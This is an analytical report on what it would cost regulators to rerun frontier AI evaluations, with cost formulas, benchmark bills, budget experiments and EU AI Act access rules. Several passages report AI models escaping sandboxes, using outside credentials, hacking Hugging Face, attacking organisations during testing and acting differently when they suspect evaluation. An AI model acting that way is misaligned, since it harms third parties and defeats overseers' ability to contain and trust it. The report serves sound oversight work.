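# What It Would Cost Regulators to Rerun Frontier AI Evaluations

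## What it takes to rerun a developer's tests

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model before releasing it. These structured tests, called evaluations, check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether its protections against misuse hold up, and how it behaves when it works on its own. The developer publishes the results with the model in a long document called a system card, and governments mostly rely on that document. To confirm the results for itself, a public body would have to rerun the tests on the same model. That takes computing power, skilled staff, secure places to run the tests, and enough time before the launch for the results to matter.

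### What developers test and what they hand over

A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and compares the results with thresholds from the company's safety policy. For weapons, the company separates CB-1, help with making known ones, from CB-2, help with making novel ones, and credits Opus 5.5 with CB-1 only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names four of the company's cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, and the sets can be large. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), one of Anthropic's benchmarks covers 1,829 previously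 published software vulnerabilities, of which Mythos 5.2, the company's November 2026 model, rediscovered 89.6%.

Safeguard tests examine a model's training to refuse and its classifiers, which are separate filters that block risky requests. Testers attack these protections with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat them, or with prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model will read. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October safety documentation, covers jailbreaks and prompt injection in separate sections.

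OpenAI also tests its models' conduct there, such as whether they obey restrictions and respect warnings. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reports.

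Some tests are trials with people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial with two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, who were given 16 hours to finish with the model's help. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A strict uplift trial would measure this difference instead of estimating it, by having a second group work unaided, and so would need more people.

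The public sees all this as scores and prose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) objects that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some outsiders get more access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But such access depends on private contracts, and the paper notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Outsiders may also test a different version of the model from the one the public gets. According to thezvi, METR had an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

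### One automated test, step by step

In one task from the cyber family, the model must find the flaw in a program and prove it by making the program crash. The tester sets up an isolated computer with the program and the tools a human analyst would want, then sends the model the instruction as text. A language model can only reply with text, so the tester connects it to a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes, sends back the output and repeats. Each round is called a turn, and a hard task can take hundreds.

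The tester also has to decide when to end an unsuccessful attempt. The usual limit is a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are word fragments, and developers bill by them. At every turn the model rereads everything that has happened so far, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the cost. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the model. Over 100 turns the model writes only 50,000 tokens but reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), about 10.1 million. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, this attempt would cost about $83, nearly all of it for rereading. Developers commonly discount text that the model has already processed, so real bills run lower.

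Cyber tasks are convenient to score because a script can check for the crash when the attempt ends. A test of conduct, or a written plan from a human trial, often needs a grader, either an expert or another model, whose mistakes affect the score.

A single attempt is weak evidence of how well a model can do a task, since the model will take a different path each time. If the chance of success is *p*, the success rate over *n* attempts has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), which is 22 percentage points for five attempts at a task the model completes half the time. These errors average out over a large benchmark, so a score near 90% from a single pass through 1,829 tasks has a standard error of at most about 0.7 points. Repetition matters more for rare successes, because a real attacker can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds at a particular attack once in twenty attempts has about a 40% chance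 (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten.

Test results also depend on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools, a bigger budget or a special version of the model. For its test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses.

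Developers also run the same model in several configurations, which can score quite differently. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, so an inspector who tested Fable's hacking ability through the ordinary product would partly be measuring Opus 4.8. Configurations also differ in how much reasoning the developer allows before an answer. For the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations, such as those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings on offer, because the vast majority of use happens there. That makes sense for describing typical use, but a regulator worried about atypical users would choose differently.

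### Three levels of checking

The cheapest check is reanalysis, in which the regulator obtains the developer's tasks, scoring code and transcripts of each attempt, and examines them without running the model. Analysts need very little computing power to find broken tasks, wrong scores and averages that do not follow from the data. They cannot tell whether the developer handed over every attempt, or whether a better scaffold would have succeeded where the developer's failed.

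A regulator can instead reproduce the test with the developer's model, tasks, scaffold and budget. This shows whether the result is real and stable, and it takes about as much computing as the original. The regulator needs the test environments and any special variant of the model that the developer used. The rerun also repeats any flaws in the original design. Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI found a similar trend in its own models, judging by the passages from its November card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A faithful rerun would give the model the same cues that it is being tested.

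In a reproduction with its own elicitation, the regulator investigates the same question using a different method. Its engineers build their own scaffold, set their own budgets and perhaps write new tasks. Of the three checks, only this one can reveal an ability the developer missed, but it also requires the most work from skilled staff. A higher score than the developer's means the developer underestimated the model, assuming the scoring is sound, while a lower score may only mean that the regulator's engineers know the model less well.

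Brundage and colleagues propose a similar gradient for audits of whole companies, with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels auditors rely on what the company gives them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. The levels do not map neatly onto reruns of single tests, but in both cases it seems that the less a checker trusts the company, the more work it has to do itself.

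### The cost identity

The bill for a rerun has a simple structure:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_i \left(T_i \times A_i \times K_i \times c_i\right) + S + H + F$$

The sum runs over each test *i*, where *T* is the number of tasks, *A* the attempts per task, *K* the number of configurations and *c* the average cost of one attempt. *S* is the cost of staff, *H* the cost of human trials and expert baselines (measurements of how well skilled people do the same tasks), and *F* the fixed cost of building and securing the test environments.

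At $83 per attempt, one pass through a benchmark of 1,829 tasks costs about $150,000. Five attempts per task in two configurations raise that to $1.5 million. These totals are illustrations rather than estimates, because the length of the attempt behind the $83 is made up, but they show how the terms multiply. A regulator that runs one attempt per task in one configuration saves nine-tenths of the computing. If the developer provides free access, *c* drops towards zero for the regulator and the developer bears the cost.

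Everything inside the sum must be paid again for each new model. So must the human trials and much of the staff time, because a scaffold that works well for one model may work badly for the next. New models come out quickly. Anthropic published its cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on 1 and 22 September 2026, then released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The regulator can reuse an expert baseline for as long as it keeps the task. It pays *F* mostly once, though tasks stop being useful when models solve nearly all of them or when the answers leak into training data.

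Securing the environments is a real expense. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that OpenAI's models hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Public testers have the same problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's own count of nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs.

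### Who can demand access

A testing institute such as AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mostly relies on agreements to get the models it evaluates, whereas a regulator can demand a model and punish a refusal. Few bodies have both testing skill and legal power. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which exclude the United States and China, almost no evaluation body has the power to act on what it finds, and only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

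The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include every model named above. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under Article 92 of the Act (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 92* page), the Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, either because the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that fails to provide access risks a fine.

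The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up), the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also specify a minimum speed and throughput, and require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try. On paper, that is enough for the regulator to reproduce the tests with its own elicitation. The articles on access and experts contain no rule on who pays for the computing. Under those articles, the Commission must also consider any contract between an expert and any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, which could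 shrink a small pool of qualified people.

As far as public statements show, the Commission has not yet used its power to carry out evaluations. It began with formal requests for information, sent on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the first steps are always requests for information, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. Those proceedings can end in fines, but the Commission may carry out an evaluation without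 opening them.

In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Mätzler notes that the Office has at least appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

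Timing may be the weak point. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the EU will not apply the rules while a model is still in testing, unless it gets out and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think even this exception stretches the Act. If the official's reading holds, a rerun under Article 92 would normally start after the model is public. In urgent cases, however, the Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the market.

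### Where the cost figures come from

Most evidence about the cost covers only one or two terms of the identity. Metered bills from published test runs give *c* precisely, but only for one benchmark at one budget, and they usually leave out the cost of engineers. Controlled experiments show how far a score moves when testers spend more, which helps in choosing *A* and the token budget but doesn't give a price for a whole suite. People who have tried to reproduce published scores can describe the labour involved and the details that were missing, but mostly for public benchmarks, which are easier to rerun than a developer's private ones. Human trials add costs for recruitment and expert time. Case reports from outside evaluators tend to list days of access but seldom costs, and testing institutes' public accounts don't break spending down by test. Fees in other industries, such as those the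 US Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies for review, show what firms will pay a regulator to examine a different kind of product. A cost model can combine all of these sources, but it has to assume whatever they leave out. Because the main terms multiply, guesses that are three times too high for both the number of attempts and the cost per attempt make the estimated computing bill nine times too high.

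## What published test runs have cost in compute

The average cost of one attempt, *c* in the identity, has the best public evidence of any term. Evaluation software can log every token a model reads and writes, so researchers can multiply the counts by the developer's prices and publish the total. Published totals range from under a dollar to more than $220,000 because models differ widely in price and "one evaluation" can mean anything from a quick pass through forty office tasks to repeated attempts, some lasting days, at open problems in mathematics.

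### One pass through many benchmarks

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or about $1.84 per attempt. They tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The models worked as agents, using a scaffold that let them act over many turns, and each pairing of model and scaffold tried each task once. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, and the team left cybersecurity for a future version.

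*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the cost of a slightly larger copy of the leaderboard at about $46,000 for 242 runs. A run is one agent's pass through one benchmark. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, the median run cost $140 and the most expensive cost $2,829. Token prices explain much of the gap. In September 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold also affects cost. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-navigation tasks, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to run GPT-5 in one scaffold and $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 in another, and the scores differed by two percentage points.

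The upper ends of these ranges are probably too low. The team did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because it expected the run to cost about $20,000, half the cost of the whole project. Academics can substitute a cheaper model, as this team did, but a regulator checking a launch has to test the model being launched. The dataset has since grown to 29,923 attempts, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing because the runs cost so much.

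*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, sets the leaderboard's prices beside those of longer tests:

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software bugs, once each | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | One agent, 300 web tasks, once each | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | One agent, 165 questions, once each | $7.80 to $2,829 |
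| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers to replicate, plus grading | about $9,500 |

MLE-bench and PaperBench, both from OpenAI, test skill at AI research, so they are the closest in the table to what a regulator would want to rerun. On PaperBench, the tokens for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, cost about $400 per attempt, or $8,000 for one attempt at each of the 20 papers. Grading those attempts with a cheaper model costs $1,320. Grading them with o1 would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as the attempts themselves. On MLE-bench, about half the cost is hardware, because the agent trains models on a rented graphics processor. The 1,800 hours cost $2,700 at $1.50 an hour, and a regulator would still have to pay this even with free access to the developer's model.

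The same article estimates that running every attempt on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. On 50 tasks that a model solves half the time, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points with one pass and 2.5 with eight, so spending eight times as much makes the result a bit less than three times as precise.

Ndzomga reduces evaluation costs by running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removes 44–70% of the tasks and still ranks agents in nearly the right order, but it predicts their actual scores much less well, especially when the scaffold is new. The ranking is enough for a leaderboard, but a regulator checking whether a model has crossed a threshold needs the score itself, so it can't expect much of this saving.

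### Cyber tests

The most relevant published costs come from AISI, a government tester. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave recent models unusually large budgets, because these models keep solving more tasks as the budget grows. AISI limited each attempt to 50 million tokens and paid about $10 for an average attempt and under $60 for the most expensive. Irregular instead limited attempts to 1,000 turns and paid under $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few.

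Suppose a testing institute has 71 such tasks and attempts each five times. At $10 per attempt, the compute costs $3,550. A long exercise, such as a multi-step attack on a simulated company network, would need a larger token limit. Doubling AISI's figures for a 100-million-token limit gives $20 for an average attempt and up to $120 for an expensive one. At an assumed $80 per attempt, ten attempts would cost $800.

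In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran Cybench, a public set of 39 hacking challenges, three times per model with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. The 117 attempts cost a total of $42.47 for GPT-5.5 and $94.58 for Claude Opus 4.8.

A test run can also cost little because the model refuses the tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, at a total cost of $1.64. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117, scored 9.4% and cost $1.55. After OpenAI verified the team's account, Sol scored 87.2% on the same challenges, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs.

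### Why bills fall below the token limit

A typical list price for text that a frontier model reads is $5 per million tokens. At that price, an attempt that used up AISI's 50-million-token limit would cost $250. AISI's attempts cost $10 on average, partly because attempts end early when the model solves the task or gives up. In the Cybench runs, GPT-5.5 used 17% of the $246 that the caps allowed.

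The other reason is caching, in which developers store the text a model has already processed and charge less for rereading it. On *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, about 97% of tokens were input. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. GPT-5.5's cached input is also a tenth of the price of its new input.

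Caching cuts the cost of the earlier example, a 100-turn attempt at the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, from $83 to about $11.50. The model reads only 200,000 tokens for the first time, which costs $1.60 at $8 per million. It rereads 9.9 million tokens for $7.92, assuming the discount is again tenfold, and writes 50,000 for $2. The total excludes the fee that some developers charge for storing the text.

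The same prices can update the 71-task suite, with its 355 attempts, for a model of late 2026:

| Assumption | Per attempt | 355 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt uses 50 million tokens, with no caching | $408 | $145,000 |
| Every attempt uses 50 million tokens, with caching | $57 | $20,000 |
| AISI's average attempt at Fable 5.2's prices | $16 | $5,700 |

The top two rows assume the same mix of new, reread and written text as the 100-turn example. The last row assumes that AISI's models cost about as much per token as Opus 4.6. Fable 5.2 would then be 1.6 times as expensive, and the ten network attempts would cost $1,280 instead of $800. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 25, so an outsider can't estimate a test's bill well from its token limit alone.

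Published bills don't always price input and output tokens separately. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents, gives $3,272 for Claude Fable 5, $2,502 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each total matches the model's tokens per task multiplied by a single price for that model and by the number of tasks, which is the same for every model. For GPT-5.5 that price is $30 per million tokens, which *TraceBench* lists as the price for output only. If most of the tokens were input, the real bills were probably several times lower.

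Other test runs from the second half of 2026 mostly cost hundreds or low thousands of dollars for one pass. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of its 555 business-software tasks at $191 for Claude Opus 5, $107 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $16 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, before any caching discount. One pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software-engineering tasks, costs over $2,200 for the most expensive model that *EarlyEval* (2026) lists. Testing a model's use of an ordinary computer desktop can cost thousands of dollars, which *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives as a likely reason that OSWorld, an earlier benchmark of this kind, used only one run. *Frontier3DBench* (2026) asks agents to build 3D scenes, and its 145 tasks cost $146 with OpenAI's Sol ($1.01 per task), $809 with OpenAI's Astra ($5.58) and $3,070 with Anthropic's Opus ($21.17). Sol had the highest score.

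### Tasks that use the whole budget

A test run costs less than its spending limits allow only if some attempts end early. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, which ended after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of Astra's run at roughly $20,000, nearly all of the $20,400 that the limits allowed. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), every attempt by the other four models also ran out of budget, so the whole comparison may have cost about $100,000.

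The team then tried Astra again on most of the problems, often with larger budgets. This brought the total for Astra to over $220,000 and produced three more solutions. Costs for the same problem varied a good deal. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each. Another cost $405 the first time and $1,384 the second, after 84 hours of work. The team attempted 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures two to five times each, and Astra solved none.

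A dangerous-capability test at the edge of a model's ability would probably be more like this than like Cybench. If a model fails nearly every task and keeps trying, the token budget determines the cost.

The Erdős run also went over budget by accident. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software tracked spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so the 65 attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually spent $545–572 each. The run must therefore have used at least $35,000 of compute, and the $20,000 figure presumably counts only the first $300 of each attempt. A regulator testing a model before launch could have the same problem, because the model may not have a list price yet.

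Tasks also become less useful once their solutions are published. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a batch of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch can compare models trained on those solutions only on the remaining problems.

### Cheaper performance, more expensive models

Whether testing gets cheaper over time depends on what stays fixed. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected benchmark scores and token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted

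$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t$$

where *price* is the cost of running the whole benchmark and *t* is the date. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes for a given score. Among the models that offered the best score for the money, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs and the only agent benchmark of the three, the estimate is 4.7, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32. Those data are compatible with no fall at all.

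Meanwhile, the cost of running the best-scoring model at any given time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen at once because better models read and write far more text. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a price that falls tenfold while a small improvement in the score takes a hundred times more computation, so a record score costs ten times as much as before. The evidence for the rising trend is thin, since the paper's samples include only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

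A regulator that tests each new flagship model at launch faces the rising cost trend. If a suite that costs $5,700 today followed that trend, it would cost between $17,000 and $103,000 next year. The falling trend makes it cheaper to check whether small, cheap models now have an ability that worried the regulator a year earlier. Waiting doesn't reliably make the original model cheaper to test. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a company changing the price of an existing proprietary model, although Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80%.

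In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord looked for the same pattern in longer tasks. He used a METR chart that plots spending against the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Dividing cost by length gives an hourly rate to compare with about $120 for a human engineer. At their most economical, the models in the chart cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3). The rate climbs steeply near a model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. The rate for o3 reached $350 an hour. Ord thinks the OpenAI figures may be several times too high, because METR had apparently estimated the prices.

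Even with that correction, the shape of the curves matters here, because capability tests push models to their limits, where rates are highest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord compared only models that were state of the art at release, and so missed how quickly a given ability gets cheaper afterwards. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini generated 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 generated 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch also credits Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, with the point that even a high initial price should be compared with what people would charge for the task. These are good answers to Ord's worry about the economics of AI, but they help a regulator less, because a regulator needs the result when the model is new.

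### What the bills leave out

Published totals rarely include failed pilots. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs when they discovered that one of their scaffolds contained examples from the benchmark, and they threw those results out. The figures from *Frontier3DBench* cover only the final, successful attempt to generate each scene, so a regulator that budgeted from them would set aside nothing for crashes and restarts.

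Almost all published cost figures leave out staff time. Before Kapoor and colleagues wrote shared software for their leaderboard, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. Writing that software was itself a large engineering project, which included a system to manage hundreds of virtual machines. Kassianik and colleagues' cost figures exclude infrastructure and the hours analysts spend reviewing results. When the compute for a cyber benchmark costs $42, a few days of an engineer's salary will cost far more.

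Some researchers also pay less than the list price. OpenAI gave the leaderboard team free credits for its models. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how agents forecast world events, ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on subscription plans at about $220 a month each. It estimates that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much.

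## Experiments on how testing effort changes the score

A regulator can spend less by lowering the token limit, but that may also lower the model's score. In a table of results, a model that ran out of tokens looks the same as one that can't do the task. Several teams have measured how much scores depend on the tester's budget, AISI most systematically.

### Raising the limit on seven benchmarks

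In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on seven benchmarks, but ran only two of the models on all seven. Their main experiment was a controlled comparison of three versions each of Anthropic's Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4). AISI released the results for five benchmarks: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many academic fields), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical questions).

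Every model used the same simple scaffold, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct one. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts per task in each condition, for a total of 3,980 attempts over 398 tasks.

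For the other two benchmarks, the team reused AISI's earlier data on cyberattack skills. Ten models had tried 71 hacking challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five models had tried The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. These models also had five attempts at each task and were told when they had succeeded.

The table compares scores at the usual budgets in published evaluations with scores at AISI's limits, averaged over the six models and both conditions. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

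| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
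| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ± figures are presumably the spread between models. They are almost as large as the two biggest gains, so some models gained very little and others perhaps twenty points. The FrontierMath result is also fragile because it comes from 12 tasks, and 11.7 points equals about 1.4 tasks.

Terminal-Bench looks insensitive to the token budget, but AISI's limit was only 37% above the usual one, and the gain per tenfold increase is close to FrontierMath's. McFadyen and colleagues also measured from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the range of published budgets. Most tasks normally get far fewer, since the benchmark's time limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours with a median of 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports that going to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks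 by about 25%. The budget clearly matters for software tasks, although on SWE-Bench Pro the models reach most of their eventual score by 16 million tokens.

Some scores were still rising at the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, over the last doubling before the limit, the score grew by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the hacking challenges were still improving. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models had levelled off, but most later ones had not. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently couldn't get any further and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern,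 and HealthBench scores were flat for every model.

Newer models made better use of large budgets. On the hacking challenges, the ranking by score at the full budget almost matched the ranking by release date (a correlation of 0.94). Newer models solved more of the hard tasks and solved them more consistently, though they did not always need fewer tokens for a given task. A budget that was high enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's.

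The rules for submitting answers also affect the score. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was right, even if the model later gave a different answer. Compared with counting only the first answer, this added between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model got feedback and 9.3 when it didn't. Feedback is realistic for a cyberattack, because an attacker can see whether an exploit worked. It is less realistic for open-ended scientific reasoning, where there may be no quick way to check the answer. A regulator that allowed one answer where the developer had allowed several would get a lower score from the same model at the same token limit.

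### Why "cannot" costs more than "can"

AISI and Irregular had already seen the effect in cyber tests, in the experiment that produced the bills of about $10 per attempt. They gave some of their private tasks to models released before and during November 2025. The older models gained less from larger token budgets, while the newer ones kept improving up to the token limits. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that its samples are too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the model rather than the scaffold.

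Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, meaning that each doubling added about the same number of points. If *S* is the success rate, *B* the token budget and *d* the gain per doubling, then

$$S(B) = S(B_0) + d \cdot \log_2(B/B_0)$$

Gaining another *k* × *d* points takes *k* more doublings, so it costs 2ᵏ times as much. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points for a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's suite of 71 cyber tasks costs about $20,000 to run when each of its 355 attempts uses 50 million tokens, so it would then cost about $500,000. According to AISI, a recent model has already used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, in which models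 rebuild existing software from scratch, and made progress that earlier models could not.

Showing that a model can do a task costs much less than showing that it can't. One verified success is enough to show that it can, but a failure shows only that the model didn't do the task within the budget. No model that AISI tested completed the cyberattack test The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded all of them as unable to do it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Regulators therefore face the higher cost when they check a developer's claim that its model has not crossed a danger threshold. They have little reason to pay for a second opinion when the developer concludes that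 it has.

Low token limits reduce scores most on long tasks. In both cyber and software engineering, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task rose with the time a skilled person would take. Low limits therefore shorten the measured time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' cyber horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. When AISI described its suite in *How fast*, the longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. For models of the past year, the trend in time horizons is also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

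A tester doesn't have to pay for a separate run at each budget, because an attempt that ran to 50 million tokens also shows whether the model had succeeded by 10 million. Kassianik and colleagues applied this to their hacking challenges by replaying each finished attempt as if it had ended at $0.80 instead of $2.10. The lower cap would have lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.8 by 18.8 points (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1), DeepSeek V4 Flash by 10.3 points (4.3 to 17.1) and GPT-5.5 by only 2.6 points (0 to 6.0). The method works as long as the model doesn't know its limit, as was the case here, since a model that knows it has little money left might work differently.

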